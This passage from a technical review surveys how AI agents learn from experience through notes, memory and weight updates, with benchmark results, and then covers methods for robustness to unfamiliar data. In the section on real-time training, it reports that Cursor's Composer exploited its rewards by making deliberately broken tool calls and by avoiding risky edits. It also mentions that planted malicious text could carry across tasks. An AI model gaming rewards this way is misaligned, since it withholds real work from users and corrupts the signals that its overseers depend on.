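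The main danger is that a note may preserve a wrong conclusion without the evidence needed to correct it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on newly invented games with hidden rules. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, one agent's memory system added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

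Notes from one task can also mislead an agent in the next. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents build a series of machine learning models. In one case, very specific notes from earlier tasks kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of model. Qin and colleagues also warn that malicious text planted during one task could affect later ones, though they didn't test this.

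### The weights

If developers train a model on its experience, the model can use what it learned without a record of that experience in its context window. But a bad update affects every later conversation, and training can cause catastrophic forgetting.

The company Cursor updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights by reinforcement learning, and tests the new version before releasing it. The short cycle keeps the training close to on-policy.

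In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and they don't show whether the model lost abilities that its users rarely need.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

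Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose combining notes and training in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. Their system extracts general lessons from users' interactions, then trains them into the weights, again on-policy.

Test-time training goes further and updates some weights while the model is reading. In a common design, part of the network acts as a small memory that learns to return a value v when given a key k, both computed from the text. Each new pair triggers a gradient step:

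new W = W − (learning rate) × (Wk − v)kᵀ

This is the same update as in the two-weight model of forgetting, so storing a new pair can again change what the memory returns for an earlier one. Suppose the memory starts at W = (0, 0), the learning rate is 1, and the first pair has key (1, 0) and value 3. The first step changes W to (3, 0), which returns exactly 3 for that key. The second pair has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 1. The memory returns 1.8 for this key, so the second step changes W to (2.52, −0.64). The memory now returns the correct 1 for the second key, but 2.52 instead of 3 for the first. This drop of 0.48 is the size of the error on the second pair before the second step, 0.8, times the dot product of the two keys, 0.6.

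Nested Learning, an approach from Google Research, is designed to limit such losses by updating different groups of weights at different rates. The fast-updating groups adapt to the current text, while the slow-updating ones retain information that stays useful for longer. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, adds a separate "sleep" phase in which the model absorbs new facts.

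It isn't yet clear how much these designs would help a deployed agent. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Bench* that researchers usually judge test-time training by how well a model predicts text, absorbs given facts or performs a new task after training on examples of it. None of these tests directly measures whether an agent improves from one job to the next. Asawa, Li, Qin and colleagues all tested agents with frozen weights, so their results can't show whether weight updates would work better than notes.

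### Measuring the value of experience

A strong model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, therefore runs each system twice. In one run it keeps its memory from problem to problem, and in the other it starts afresh each time. The gain is the difference:

gain = (reward with memory) − (reward without memory)

To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain possible. If an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

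The benchmark has 301 problems in six domains: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. Column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries as it answers more questions.

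Halfway through this task, tables get new names and some columns change format. The agent is told about the change but has to work out what earlier knowledge still applies. Asawa and colleagues found that leading systems often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the normalised gain for the three models tested with more than one kind of memory.

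| Memory | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad maintained by the model | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |
| Coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% | not tested |

The best system kept the full record in its context window. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as the full record and gained less than half as much. But dedicated memory sometimes did as well or better. Mem0 matched the full record, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than with the full record. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 has a higher gain with GPT-5.4 than the full record does (0.224 against 0.189).

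The leaderboard had no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 in late November 2026, so it provides little evidence about current frontier models. The sequences are also short, at 12 to 120 problems each. A full record becomes harder to keep over thousands of problems, and external memory or weight updates might then have an advantage.

The best system's gains came mostly from a few domains. Sonnet 4.6 clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but learned very little in software engineering, disease studies or poker. Almost all of GPT-5.4's gain from the full record came from repeatedly seeing the same version of a task. When the version changed, its earlier experience barely helped on the first new problem.

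### Raw records or extracted lessons?

*Learn2Play Bench*, published in October 2026, compares memory methods with newer models. Its 20 games have rules that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times. The table gives the average of their highest scores, on a normalised scale.

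| Memory between games | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Complete record | 63.3 | 60.9 |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| A prompt revised after each game (EvoTest) | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| Procedures taken from successful games (AWM) | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent that manages its own files | 68.5 | 74.5 |

Of the first five options, the complete record worked best with Kimi K3 but not with Opus 5, so keeping the raw evidence isn't always better than summarising it. Both models did best with OpenCode, which lets the model control when it rereads earlier feedback, runs a calculation or checks a plan. Some of that advantage may come from the tools rather than from better memory.

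The games also provide good evidence that retained experience causes improvement. Without memory, Kimi K3's average score barely changed between its early and late games (+0.3 points), and Opus 5's fell by 5.1 points. With the complete record, Kimi K3's score rose by 16.9 points and Opus 5's by 11.4.

Li and colleagues also tested people. The best human player had a higher peak score (84.3) than the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode (80.1), but the agent had the higher average, 61.0 against 53.5. The human players tried more varied strategies, whereas agents often stopped exploring once they found one that partly worked.

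Experience may help an agent find a good solution sooner without leading to a better one in the end. Qin and colleagues gave five agents 30 minutes for each machine learning task and compared agents that kept their history and files with agents that started afresh. A quarter of the way through, the best solution so far scored an average of 24.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with experience. By the deadline, the difference had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a clearly better result, by 7.6 points, while the other four agents' results changed by less than one point.

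Notes from related tasks didn't reliably help either. In a separate experiment on energy forecasting, Qin and colleagues gave agents notes from related or unrelated tasks. The related notes had little effect on three models' final results and worsened GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Part of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from how much their tasks have in common. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built task sequences in which the solution to an early task is designed to help with a later one, and compared them with ordinary sequences. The ordinary sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. On them, memory often produced only small gains and sometimes made performance worse. A poor result on unrelated tasks therefore doesn't prove that a memory system can't learn.

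Some benchmarks of continual learning don't isolate the effect of memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five linked levels. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. The median system's pass rate was 5.3 percentage points higher when it received feedback on a failed attempt and could try once more. Agents kept their memory in both conditions, so this difference measures the value of feedback and a second attempt.

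### A board game that models learned to play

Results in this area can become outdated within months. Epoch AI, a research group, tests agents on Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. Agents play the first five in-game days repeatedly and can take notes. They try to complete up to 21 objectives, and only their last playthroughs count.

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. Damage in the game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage, and a random player loses 3.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both lost 2.1, with no lasting improvement, and they tried few different decks. A strategy guide by an experienced player added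 only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

Epoch AI then began to measure learning more directly, by comparing the better of the last two scores in a run of ten playthroughs with the better score in a run of two. The difference reflects eight extra games of practice. At the end of July, this difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from a single experimental setting, so its typical gain may be smaller.

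For a human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, paid them by the hour and gave them ten playthroughs each. Thirteen stayed in the study, and the best score was 21 out of 21. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average scored above the median human and have occasionally matched the best human score. The comparison is rough because the group was small and drawn from contacts of the benchmark's creators.

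GPT-6 Astra's first results relied on one card that let it avoid much of the difficulty that fatigue and travel add to the game. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September so that scores would depend on more than one trick, and its published score for Astra comes from a run with the ban. Several other models scored about the same with and without the card, so their earlier results are probably still comparable.

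Epoch AI also hired Generality Labs to audit the benchmark in July. The auditors praised it as a test of game playing but thought its setup held back the agents' learning. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so the auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, because it wants to measure whether models reorganise their notes unprompted. The October gains show that newer models can learn under these conditions, but better support might let them learn more.

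### Is learning speed doubling every three months?

*EdgeBench*, published in July 2026, measures learning within a single long task. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering and mathematical proofs, and agents can work on each for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and receiving feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, an agent's best score so far follows a smooth curve:

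S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β]

where t is the time worked, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. If S_max is 60, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 45 after six and about 51 after twelve. The curve fits the averages very closely (R² = 0.998), but single tasks often have long plateaus and sudden jumps.

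The ByteDance researchers also claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They define learning speed as the average improvement during two hours of work on 18 of the tasks, and they estimated the doubling time by fitting a line to the two best models at each release date. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which by itself would imply a doubling every 74 days.

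To separate learning from prior ability, the researchers chose tasks on which all the models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 points out of 100. But models with the same starting score can still differ in ability, and one that reasons better or knows more about the subject may improve faster. Newer models also improved their scores with a larger share of their submissions, which could mean that they learned more from feedback or that they had better ideas.

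Another *EdgeBench* experiment better isolates the effect of experience. Opus 4.8 attempted 17 tasks both in one continuous 12-hour run and in six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased between attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts. This is good evidence that the agent learned during the task, but the comparison covered only one model, so it can't show how fast the benefit of experience is growing across models.

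## How can a model be trained to hold up on unfamiliar data?

A deployed model often has to handle unfamiliar inputs correctly before it can learn from them. Developers can prepare it by training on more varied data, or by changing the training objective so that the model relies less on patterns that hold in only some of the data. Training on varied data has worked best so far. Changing the objective works well when developers know roughly which pattern will fail, but on more general tests it often does little or no better than ordinary training.

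### Shortcuts in the training data

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

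An average score can hide this. Suppose a shortcut works in 95% of test cases, where the model is right 98% of the time, and the model is right only 60% of the time on the rest:

accuracy = 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

If the rare group grows to half of all cases, overall accuracy falls to 79%, even though the model is the same. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In this example, it is 60% both before and after the rare group grows.

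Models can learn a shortcut even when a perfectly reliable feature is available. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background feature equals y in 95% of photographs (cows on grass, camels on sand) and −y in the other 5%. The shape feature is always right but fainter, at 0.5y. If both weights start at zero, the first gradient step of a standard classifier changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times the feature, which is 0.9 for background and 0.5 for shape. For a cow on sand, the score is then proportional to

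(0.5 × 0.5) − (0.9 × 1) = −0.65

so the model answers "camel". Later steps can reverse this, but only the rare photographs push the background weight down, and they make up just 5% of the data.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces such failures to two properties of the data. One is statistical, as in this example. The other is geometric. Gradient descent favours small weights, and a classifier can sometimes fit the data with smaller weights by using the shortcut for most examples and the reliable feature for the exceptions.

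When a shortcut is more reliable in the training data, a model that learns it can score higher but be less useful. In a toy simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour matched the label in 98% of training cases, and this relationship was reversed in the test data. A model trained in the ordinary way was nearly 99% accurate on the training data but 14% accurate on the test data. A model that used only shape was about 85% accurate on both.

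### A bound on the error in a new domain

Researchers call each source of data a domain, for example one hospital or one style of picture. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on how badly a classifier h, trained on a source domain, can do in a target domain:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how different the two sets of inputs look to the family of classifiers that h belongs to. Take any two classifiers from the family and compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The pair for which this rate differs most gives

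d = 2 × |(disagreement on source inputs) − (disagreement on target inputs)|

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the family can reach. It is large when no classifier in the family has low error on both domains.

Suppose the source error is 5%, the pair disagrees on 10% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, and λ is 3%. Then d is 0.4, and the target error is at most 5% + 20% + 3% = 28%. The true error may be far lower. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but they usually lack the target labels needed to estimate λ.

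The bound suggests training a model's internal features so that the domains look alike, which would make d small. Domain-adversarial training does this with an extra classifier that tries to tell which domain each input came from. The main network minimises

(loss on the labels) − μ × (loss of the domain classifier)

while the domain classifier minimises its own loss. In practice, a "gradient reversal" layer flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient on its way back into the main network, so the features become less informative about the domain.

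Matching the domains can still fail, because it can increase λ. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in both domains. In the source domain, all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, while in the target domain the backgrounds are swapped. A feature that records only the background has the same distribution in both domains, so the divergence is zero. A classifier that uses this feature can have zero source error and still get every target prediction wrong. The bound still holds because λ, calculated from this feature, is 100%.

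Label shift also causes errors when features are matched across domains. Suppose cows make up half of the source animals but 90% of the target animals. A classifier built on perfectly matched features must answer "cow" equally often in both domains, so its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 40 percentage points. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that, on tests built around spurious correlations, several domain adaptation methods did worse than plain training. It warns that matching often aligns features such as background, gender or colour.

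### Data augmentation

Plain training minimises the average loss over all examples, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation. Data augmentation keeps this objective but adds altered copies of each example:

minimise the average of loss(f(t(x)), y), over examples (x, y) and random changes t

Data augmentation alters training examples, for instance by cropping a picture, changing its colours or adding noise. These changes should leave the correct answer the same, so recolouring suits a model that recognises trucks but not one that judges whether fruit is ripe. Mixup instead blends two examples and their labels in the same proportions, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other.

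Augmentation helps most when the artificial changes resemble the real ones, and its benefit can be narrow. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested several versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, in scenes with 22 kinds of change. A version with extra training on an earlier collection of altered tasks succeeded in 59.2% of trials, compared with 59.3% for a version trained only on the original tasks.

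The form of the model can matter as well as the data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a model for tabular data that adds up smooth functions of single columns and pairs of columns. They removed connected regions from 40 datasets, trained on the remainder and tested in the gaps. Their model's performance dropped less than that of LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. Smooth functions probably extend more sensibly into a gap, but this test covers only covariate shift and one competing method.

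### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on g)

Suppose a second model is right on 94% of common cases and 88% of rare ones. Its average accuracy is 93.7%, lower than that of the model in the earlier example, so plain training favors the first model. Group DRO favors the second because its worst-group accuracy, 88%, is higher. The two models have equal average accuracy in use if the rare group grows to 12.5% of cases, and the second is more accurate if the group grows beyond that.

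The program gives each group a weight q. After each batch, it multiplies q by exp(η × loss on that group), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With η = 1, two groups with equal weights and losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get new weights of 0.29 and 0.71, so the group with the higher loss counts more in the next step.

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example. JTT avoids this by training an ordinary model first, then training again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Group DRO also has trouble with large networks, which can memorise a small group and reduce its training loss to zero without learning anything that applies to new members. As Dimitriadis and colleagues note, it therefore relies on heavy regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit its training data.

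Rare groups also make it hard to choose a method's settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used validation sets to pick settings, and in most of these sets each minority group had only two examples. Scores on those sets greatly overstated the final test results and sometimes favoured the wrong setting. A model that is right on 60% of a group has a 36% chance of getting two random members right. If ten settings gave independent results at that level, the chance that at least one would get both examples right would be about 99%.

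### Looking for stable relationships

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no labels for the shortcut, but it needs data from several environments in which the shortcut's strength varies. The idea is to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. An exact solution is impractical, so most researchers minimise

Σₑ [Rₑ + λ (dRₑ/dw)²]

where Rₑ is the loss in environment e and λ is now the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies all the model's output scores and stays fixed at 1. If the loss in an environment would fall when w changed, the model is too confident or not confident enough there, and the penalty is positive.

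Suppose a background matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, while an animal's shape matches it 80% of the time in both. On equal amounts of data from the two environments, a model that uses only the background should be 80% confident. Its score is then ±ln 4, and with the usual logarithmic loss the gradients are

ln 4 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139 and ln 4 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139

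For a model that uses only shape, both are zero. The two models have the same average loss, so only the penalty distinguishes them. If the background had matched the label 80% of the time in both environments, the penalty would also have been zero for the other model, and IRM could not have identified the shortcut.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM with similar numbers on book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one version, they inserted words that matched a text's label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. They also changed 20% of the labels at random, so that the real content did not perfectly predict the label. In two other versions, the spurious correlation came from a hidden common cause or biased selection of examples.

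When the test reversed the shortcut, IRM beat plain training in all nine combinations of text and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points because it did not use the shortcut, which still worked there. These tests suited IRM, since Grunenwald and colleagues chose environments in which the shortcut varied, then reversed it completely in the test. They also trained only a final linear layer on a frozen language model. When the shortcut consisted of actors' names, which also carry real information about a film, the penalty's strength needed careful tuning.

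### Do special methods beat plain training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that plain training, carefully implemented, matched the best of the methods designed for unfamiliar data across seven image datasets. Each dataset in its test suite, DomainBed, has several domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all the domains but one and is tested on the one left out.

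Earlier papers often compared methods under different conditions, including different ways of choosing each method's settings. How the settings are chosen matters because developers can't tune a method on labelled examples from a domain they haven't seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

IRM again performed about as well as plain training in a newer test. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) used a frozen pretrained network so that only the training objective differed. Plain training and IRM both averaged 62.2% on PACS, and they were within half a point of each other on two other datasets. The paper's own method scored higher than both on all three datasets.

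*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for why IRM worked with planted words but failed on PACS. Special methods suit simple shortcuts that change a lot between environments, such as the colour of a digit, whereas the photographs and sketches in PACS differ in many subtle features at once. Even with coloured digits, IRM's advantage over plain training shrank with more data. IRM scored 72% and plain training 69% with 500 training examples, but 91% and 90% with 2,000.

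*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The researchers trained 7,402 networks for their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, which covers six datasets. They gave all methods the same budget for trying out settings and chose settings using only the training domains. The table shows accuracy in unseen domains for plain training and three of the eight special methods. JAT uses gradient reversal, MOOSA adds tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, and MBCD trains the model partly to match a slowly changing average of its own weights. The last column is for a model trained on the target domain itself.

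| Task | Plain | JAT | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens, video and sound | 59.8 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 75.2 |

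Dong and colleagues call the improvements over plain training "marginal" and stress that no method is always best. MBCD, for example, did best on the kitchen videos but worse than plain training on motor faults and sentiment. The paper's results are somewhat more favourable than that summary. In all ten comparisons that used several training domains, JAT, MOOSA and a method called CMRF each had a higher average accuracy than plain training, by 0.4 to 8.3 percentage points. The smallest of these gains could be noise, since each figure averages only a few training runs, but MOOSA's average gain was 3.5 points. The larger problem is that on motor faults, even MOOSA was more than 20 points below a model trained on the target domain.

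### Accuracy on the line

If special objectives add little, developers might simply choose the model that is most accurate on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this often works. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on data from the training source and on shifted data. In many cases, the models lay close to a straight line:

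Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It converts 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data gets 69.1% on shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets 93.3%, so both lose accuracy but the second is still more accurate.

The table shows how closely the models followed a line, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

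| Familiar and shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a newly collected set of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and a newly collected set of the same kind | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images and images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras and cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

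Models of different sizes, or trained on different amounts of data, usually fell on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data. The clearest exception involved tissue samples from a new hospital, which had been stained and photographed differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this spread but didn't remove it.

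### Broad pretraining and CLIP

The line also gives researchers a stricter test of robustness, because a model has to do better on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, passed this test. It consists of an image network and a text network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, the image network produces vectors u and the text network vectors v, and training minimises

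−(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ)]

together with the same expression with images and captions swapped. The loss is low when each picture's vector is closer to its own caption than to the others, and τ sets how sharply the model distinguishes between them. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on the test's own categories.

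Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that an open version of CLIP did worse than models trained on ImageNet on ImageNet's own test photographs, but better on sketches and other artistic versions of the same objects. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing where the training images came from had a large effect on robustness, while changing the number of images, the captions or the loss function had little or none.

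CLIP's training data may have contained the test conditions. A sketch is unfamiliar to a model trained on photographs, but the internet has many sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP's open training set contained near-copies of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet. CLIP was right on 69% of the sketches with near-copies in its training data and on 35% of those least like anything in it.

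Researchers tested whether CLIP is robust because its training data contains close matches to the test images. They removed every training image that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet was, then trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches can't explain most of CLIP's robustness.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed a broader set of images, training CLIP on 57 million natural photographs with no drawings, paintings or other renditions. It compared this model with models trained on random samples of the same size. CLIP did considerably worse on renditions when trained without them, at every scale. The two experiments are compatible, because removing the closest matches to a test sketch leaves many other sketches in the training data. CLIP probably didn't need to see near-copies of the test images, but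 it benefited from seeing other images in the same general style. This evidence suggests that broad pretraining helps largely because it leaves fewer kinds of data unfamiliar to the model.

*Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that pretraining on web data has greatly raised scores on tests of unseen domains, so a higher score may not mean that a newer method applied after pretraining is better.

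### Averaging the weights

Fine-tuning CLIP on a particular dataset raises its accuracy there but tends to reduce its robustness elsewhere. In 2021, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging each weight before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − α) w_before + α w_after

The average ranges from the original model at α = 0 to the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Averaging requires no extra training, and the resulting model runs as fast as a single model.

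In the two-weight example, averaging gives (0.5, 1), the same compromise EWC reached, and solves neither task exactly. But a classifier only has to give the right answer the highest score. Suppose the original model gives "dog" a probability of 70% for a sketch of a dog, but 40% for a photograph. Fine-tuning on photographs changes these to 40% and 90%. If averaging the weights roughly averages the outputs, the averaged model gives about 55% and 65%. Both are above 50%, so with two possible answers it is right both times.

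Averaging the weights of two deep networks works only if the weights between them also perform well. That is usually true when one network was fine-tuned from the other, but not when the two were trained separately from random weights. Wortsman and colleagues reported gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Related methods average weights from different points in one training run to look for what *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) calls "flat or stable solutions", where small changes in the weights do little harm.

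### Where the trend breaks

A model that relies on a shortcut can gain accuracy on familiar data while losing it elsewhere, so higher accuracy on familiar data should not always come with higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real cases in which models that did better on familiar data did worse after the shift. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best familiar accuracy will miss such cases, because they discard the models that would have done best after the shift.

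In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark can't test resistance to spurious correlations if models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on its unfamiliar data, because its shifts don't make the shortcuts harmful. They found this pattern in most of the popular benchmarks they examined. This offers another reason why plain training did so well on DomainBed, since its tests may seldom have penalised the reliance on shortcuts that the special methods were meant to fix.

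Average accuracy on a benchmark can also hide harmful shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which shifted examples each of hundreds or thousands of models got right. They then used a program to search for a large subset on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data was 0.86 over the whole test set. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60.

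An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the subset contains 77% of the images, and model A is right on 70% of the subset and 95% of the remaining images, while model B is right on 72% of the subset and 80% of the rest. Model A does worse on the subset but better overall, at 75.8% against 73.8%.

A search through so many examples might turn up a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers checked each subset on models that had played no part in choosing it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The subsets also made some sense to people. In wildlife camera photographs, for example, the chosen images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest showed bobcats centred and in daylight. The size of the effect varied widely. For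 sketches in PACS, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

A model that does well on one test of unfamiliar data may not do well on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tracked language models' scores on several such tests during fine-tuning and compared them after controlling for accuracy on familiar data. The scores were positively correlated for some pairs of tests and negatively correlated for others, and the pattern varied from model to model.

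Hazratian and Zia tried to predict robustness from familiar data alone, using the arrangement of a network's internal features. Across saved versions of a network, their main measure correlated with accuracy on shifted data at −0.88. A much simpler measure, the average length of the feature vectors, had a slightly stronger correlation of −0.91. Because the versions came from different stages of training, both measures may partly reflect how far training had progressed.

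### Newer models that combine images and text

Broad pretraining has not removed the problem from models that answer questions about pictures. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (October 2026) asked 18 openly available models whether certain objects were in a photograph. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room, whether or not they were there. A model's rank on the random objects was almost unrelated to how often it reported suggested objects that were absent (rank correlation −0.15).

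They then measured each model's dependence on a cue by editing 100 images so that the cue pointed to the wrong answer. For scene context, they erased an object but left the things usually found near it. They predict a model's error in a new domain as

(error on ordinary questions) + (extra error when the cue misleads) × (share of questions where it misleads)

which is the arithmetic of the 96.1% example in another form. On new images from two collections, where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by this formula gave an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by ordinary error. On a third collection, it brought no improvement. The method also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new domain to estimate how often the cue misleads. A model's dependence on scene context said little about its dependence on misleading text in the image, so each cue needs its own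 test.

Fine-tuning a model on many kinds of spurious correlation can help it handle new kinds. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two models fine-tuned this way improved on kinds they had not trained on, and the gain grew with the variety in the training set. But both models became less accurate on ordinary questions, and IRM also lowered accuracy on ordinary data.

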